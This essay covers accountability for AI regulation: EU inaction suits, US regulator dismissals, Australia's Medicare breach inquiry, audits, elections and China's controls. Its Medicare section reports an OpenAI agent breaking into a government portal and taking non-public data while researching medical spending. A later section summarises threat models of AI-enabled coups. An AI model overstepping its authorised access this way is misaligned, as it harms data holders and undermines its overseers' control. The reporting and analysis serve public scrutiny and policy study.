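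Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows legal challenges to an EU institution's failure to act. The complainant must first call on the institution to act. If the institution has not stated its position within two months, the complainant has another two months to go to court. Member states and the European Parliament can use this procedure fairly freely, but a private party can complain only about a decision that the institution should have addressed to it, or one that would have concerned it in much the same way. A fine for OpenAI would be addressed to OpenAI, so Hugging Face would struggle to sue the Commission for not imposing it. The Commission can also end the procedure by stating clearly that it will not act. The complainant then has to challenge the refusal in a different kind of case.

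These limits exist for a good reason. About 40 people at the AI Office work on safety, and a judge who ordered them to open one case would in effect be ordering them to neglect another. But the limits also mean that courts offer a decent remedy when officials misuse a formal power against a developer and a poor one when officials leave a developer alone.

### The president's power to dismiss regulators

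Congress tried to guard against both failures by making some regulators hard to dismiss. The FTC has five seats, and no more than three may be held by one party. Commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these, leaving two Republicans on the commission.

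The Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains that the Court overruled almost everything that remained of a 1935 precedent protecting such commissioners. The precedent still applies only to an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". The ruling affects more than two dozen agencies, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. The Federal Reserve has kept its independence for now, since the Court let one of its governors stay in office while her case continues.

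Chief Justice John Roberts defended the ruling by writing that only officials whom the president can remove "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. This argument relies on the democratic chain of delegation, and it has some force when a regulator does too little. Voters cannot remove an idle commissioner themselves, but if the president can remove her in the middle of a seven-year term, they can blame the president for keeping her.

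The argument is weaker when the president himself wants a company spared or punished. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the Court had turned the president's duty to execute the laws faithfully into a licence to defy them. The FTC is now investigating two companies whose heads signed an accord with Trump. If Trump wanted the agency to go easy on one of them, he could dismiss a chair who resisted, and a chair who knows this might comply without being asked.

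The ruling also makes it harder for the public to notice either failure. Texas Public Radio reports that the ruling effectively ends the requirement that the FTC be bipartisan. A commissioner from the other party has a vote, access to the files and a reason to complain publicly. Rebecca Slaughter, the dismissed commissioner the case is named after, was one of two commissioners who opposed Facebook's $5 billion settlement in 2019, and she published her reasons.

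Congress could still create an AI safety board, but if the board enforced rules, Congress probably could not stop a president from firing its members. It would have to protect the board by other means, such as requiring it to publish its findings by a fixed date or to send them to Congress and the president at the same time. The ruling does not affect state officials such as California's elected attorney general.

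### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislatures can examine both failures, because they can question ministers about inaction as easily as about action, but they have difficulty knowing where to look. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two methods of oversight. In a "police patrol", legislators themselves check a sample of an agency's work for violations. With a "fire alarm", they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions and complain, and legislators respond to the complaints.

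McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer "fire alarm" oversight, in which they respond to complaints instead of looking for problems themselves. Other people do most of the monitoring, the complaints concern things voters care about, and a legislator who fixes a problem gets the credit. Congress can therefore seem to neglect oversight when it has chosen a form that takes less of its own effort.

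Suppose an agency handles 1,000 AI incidents a year and badly mishandles ten. A committee that examines 20 at random has about an 18 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If each of the ten has a victim with a 30 per cent chance of noticing and complaining, the chance of at least one complaint is 97 per cent. But if each victim's chance is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one complaint is about 10 per cent, and the committee's random sample is more likely to find a mishandled case.

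The choice therefore depends on whether victims can tell that they have been harmed. Anthropic raised a loud alarm about its designation, but when an AI agent copies files from a server, there may be nobody to raise an alarm because the victims may not notice.

### An agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health body. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information.

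Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct most of what followed. The date of Services Australia's first contact with OpenAI comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian. Dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
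| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily sweep |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out |
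| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It waited about four weeks after recording the breach before warning the government, which then took nine days to tell its own leaders. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman in early September, and said Altman did not mention the breach. The government's delay also matters, because an attacker with worse intentions could have done a great deal of harm in those nine days. The warning sat unread in an inbox for the first day and a half.

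### What Parliament found out

On 6 October a parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney. The committee's 12 members came from the governing Labor Party, the opposition Liberals and independents, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear. The company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised.

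Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That was probably the hearing's most important admission, because the warning depended on the company whose agent had caused the problem. Kwon explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. Staff had also treated the matter as technical, so they wrote to a technical inbox rather than to a minister. He said the company had been trying to set a standard for its "voluntary actions", since no rule specified when it had to report.

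The committee also learned that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome mandatory reporting. OpenAI had already become faster at notifying those affected, and told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

Parliament got less out of the government at first. The emails and messages became public only on 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, who had left the Labor Party in 2024. The committee's chair, a Labor MP, had called the breach "utterly unacceptable", but a governing party's legislators have more reason to press a foreign company than their own ministers. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police told the inquiry in a written answer that they had not opened an investigation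 because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government, whose portal the agent had broken into, was the obvious body to report one.

On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies and announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Ministers also had to consider their wish for American AI companies to invest in Australia, but an inquiry that puts a failure on the front pages makes it harder for a government to do nothing.

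The government's exact promise is less clear. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to report incidents immediately. But the recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) points out. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027, and the bill's deadlines and penalties will show how much of the reporting requirement remains.

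Another recommendation was to consider a new offence of "failure to prevent", for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Veitch (2025) argues more broadly, in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, that autonomous AI is escaping the law altogether. An AI agent is not a legal person and has no intentions that a court could assess, so Veitch considers it a category mistake to call its actions legal or illegal. The proposed offence avoids this problem because it concerns the company's conduct. Britain has taken the same approach to bribery since 2010. Prosecutors would still have to learn of the harm and show which precautions were reasonable, but these are ordinary difficulties in law.

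The government was less open about its own part. It did not publish the review's full report, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Services Australia, which had left the email unread, helped carry out the review. Journalists could not read even the recommendations before questioning Albanese, according to Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. Marles said the report showed that Australia's cybersecurity agencies were among the best in the world, but the public cannot check this without the full report.

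### Auditors, ombudsmen and secret files

Auditors and ombudsmen can examine a government's work without waiting for a scandal. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, can inspect the Commission's files and recommend changes but cannot cancel a decision.

In November 2025 the Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several urgent proposals, on subjects such as companies' sustainability duties and migrant smuggling. The Commission had skipped steps that its own rules normally require, such as a full impact assessment, without properly justifying the urgency. None of these proposals concerned AI, but the criticism seems to apply to AI rule-making too, because the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties in the same month, also without a full impact assessment. The delay still became law in July 2026.

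National auditors can also examine how a government uses AI itself. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found 433 AI systems in the central government. The organisations using them had not assessed the risks of more than half. Only 5 per cent of the systems appeared in the public register of algorithms, which made it hard for the public to object to the rest. Auditors can therefore investigate both failures, but like Bovens's ombudsman they need a parliament or newspaper to act on what they find.

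Disclosure laws let outsiders help hold governments to account. In the United States, anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold confidential business information. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit made it easier for agencies to withhold information that companies had volunteered than information they had been forced to provide, reasoning that companies would otherwise stop volunteering it. In 2019 the Supreme Court made business information in general easier to withhold. A company does not have to show that disclosure would harm it, at least if it keeps the information private and the government has promised to do the same.

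This protects much of what officials and a developer exchange in a negotiation. If a developer gives the White House its containment test results under a voluntary agreement and the White House promises confidentiality, a later request for the results will probably fail. Other exemptions cover officials' internal advice and anything they classify, such as the threshold in the August testing framework. An outsider may therefore be able to read the agreement without learning what the company first offered or why officials settled for less. EU law also protects business secrets and investigations, but requires disclosure if there is an overriding public interest.

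Some secrecy is necessary for security, but governments often have their own reasons to keep quiet. Veitch cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who observes that trade-secret laws shield companies that supply governments with surveillance technology. Officials who use such systems on their own citizens may welcome the excuse not to disclose them. A legislature that required officials to publish every agreement could also require them to list what they have withheld and set a date for reconsidering it.

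### What an election can tell a government

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026) reported that they had won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and that the Associated Press estimated they would have about 255 of the 435 House seats.

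The main change for AI will be in oversight. From January, Democrats will chair the committees, which can demand documents and testimony from officials and companies. They could look into whether the government has done too little, by asking why the Super Intelligence Force has not proposed a reporting law, or whether it has misused its power, by asking for every message about Anthropic's designation. The Senate can also refuse to confirm the president's nominees, and Congress can attach conditions to the spending bills that keep the government running.

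New laws will be harder to pass. Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto", and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. By Mesa's numbers, the Democrats would need at least 35 Republicans in the House and up to 13 in the Senate. Committees can also overuse their powers, for instance by calling in a developer's staff mainly to embarrass the president. Companies that have courted Trump may start to court the Democrats, which would not make their models safer.

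The election result is very weak evidence of what voters want done about AI. NPR reports that the cost of living and perceived corruption defined the campaign, and *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory* (St. George, 2026) adds Iran to voters' reasons. Any vote is also a crude measure of what voters want, because ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers and a voter usually has two candidates who could win.

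A party can even win an election while holding the minority position on every issue. This is called Ostrogorski's paradox, after the Russian political scientist Moisey Ostrogorski. In the table, five voters each prefer party A or party B on each of three issues, and vote for the party they prefer on at least two.

| | AI rules | Prices | Foreign policy | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | A | B | A |
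| Voter 2 | A | B | A | A |
| Voter 3 | B | A | A | A |
| Voter 4 | B | B | B | B |
| Voter 5 | B | B | B | B |

Suppose five voters choose between two parties on three issues, one of which is AI, and each votes for the party they agree with on more issues. Party A can win by three votes to two even if, on each issue, three of the five voters prefer party B's policy. Real voters also care about some issues more than others. If 60 per cent want stricter AI rules but only 2 per cent would change their vote over it, a legislator can ignore the majority at little risk.

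In principle, voters can hold a government to account for both failures, and they can remove the whole government, which no court or auditor can do. Elections work best after a disaster that everyone has noticed, and much less well when the issue is a containment standard that few voters have heard of.

### Giving regulators a reason to work

Watching a regulator is easier if it has its own reasons to do the job well. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi and colleagues, 2024) studies this using evolutionary game theory, in which more successful strategies spread as others copy them. In its model, developers can build safe systems or save money by building unsafe ones. Regulators can do costly monitoring or none, and users can trust and adopt AI systems or avoid them.

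Suppose a regulator gets a budget of 10 whatever it does, and monitoring developers costs it 3 (the numbers are illustrative). A regulator that doesn't monitor keeps 3 more than one that does, so more regulators stop monitoring. Developers then cut corners because nobody punishes them, and users learn to stay away. Everyone ends up worse off than if the regulators had done their job, including the developers, who lose their customers.

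In one of the two remedies that Alalawi and colleagues find, the government recognises and rewards regulators that do a good job. With these numbers, the reward has to be worth more than 3. Some safe development and some trust then emerge if the systems are not too risky for users.

In the other case, users trust AI only when they can see that the regulator is effective. If the regulator benefits from adoption, for example because a levy on AI services funds its budget, a diligent regulator now gets a payoff of 7 and an idle one gets nothing. This gives the regulator a reason to be diligent, as long as monitoring does not cost too much.

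Both remedies face problems outside the model. The politicians who reward regulators may prefer lenient ones. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can reward obedience by letting a commissioner keep her job, and if he wants leniency, that reward encourages her to be lenient. Users would have to tell good regulators from bad ones. In an August survey cited by The Straits Times, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. Such general distrust gives a regulator no reason to improve unless better work would reduce it.

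The model also assumes that the harm falls on users, who can protect themselves by not using AI products. Hugging Face and Services Australia could not have avoided the break-ins that way. The first remedy is probably the useful part of the result for others in their position. An independent body could publish how many incidents a regulator discovered on its own and how many it learned of from the press, and legislators could consider these figures when they set the regulator's budget.

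### When the state controls the AI

Most proposals for restraining developers give governments more power over AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a small group, possibly a country's own leaders, could use advanced AI to seize power. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, but they no longer need these people if AI systems can do the same work.

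Suppose an illegal order needs 100 people, each of whom has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that everyone obeys is about 0.6 per cent (0.95¹⁰⁰). If AI does most of the work and the order needs only five people, the chance rises to 77 per cent. In reality, one refusal may not stop an order, and people often follow each other's example, but involving fewer people still means fewer chances for someone to refuse.

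Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways to use AI to seize power. A leader could openly have AI systems built to be loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone could secretly train such loyalty into systems that the military or civil service then adopts. Or a few people could keep for themselves the AI capabilities most useful for taking power, such as hacking or strategic planning. The heads of an AI company could also use the last two methods, so leaving AI entirely to the developers would not remove the danger.

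This argument is a forecast, and no government has taken power in this way. Today's agents can break into servers, but they cannot yet replace an army. The argument is still worth taking seriously because the usual checks would come too late. Courts and elections only work if people carry out the rulings and the losing candidate leaves office. Anthropic's stated reason for objecting to autonomous weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough, but on this argument a perfectly reliable weapon that obeys one person could be worse.

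Governments can regulate AI developers without adding much to the risk of a coup, because the power to inspect a model or halt a dangerous test does little to help someone stage one. Exclusive control of the strongest models could help a great deal. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI systems refuse to help with a coup, that auditors check them for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the most powerful ones. A legislature could also require several officials from different branches to approve certain military uses of AI.

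Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, would go further and use constitutional law to restore the power to refuse. They argue that a government may use AI for public functions only when the law authorizes it, that local bodies should be able to reject such systems, and that individuals may resist those that intrude on their conscience. A local veto might block a useful fraud detector as well as an oppressive surveillance system, but it would restore some of the opportunities to refuse that automation removes.

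### Strong control without accountability in China

China shows that a state can firmly control its technology companies without being accountable for how it uses that control. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can therefore intervene before a release, which American regulators mostly cannot. The same rules require AI output to uphold "core socialist values", so officials can use a check meant to catch dangerous models to block a chatbot that criticises the government.

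The state can also punish the largest companies. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Within about ten days, officials summoned him for questioning and halted the stock-market debut of his finance company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion.

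Officials had respectable reasons for both decisions. Ant arranged huge numbers of loans while banks carried most of the risk, and Alibaba had stopped merchants from selling on rival platforms. But outsiders could not find out how much Ma's speech influenced them. When Anthropic claimed that the Pentagon had punished it for speaking out, a US judge read the official memo and ruled against the government. In China, the Communist Party leads the courts. Citizens can sue government agencies and sometimes win, but a judge is very unlikely to rule that the leadership has silenced a critic.

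Voters cannot remove China's national leaders either, and censors limit what the press can report about them. That leaves few ways to correct either failure, including the failure to act when a model is dangerous but useful to the state. Officials do listen to some outsiders. After companies and scholars commented on the draft 2023 rules, the final version was milder. But officials choose whom to listen to, and the people they ignore cannot turn to an independent court or a competitive election.
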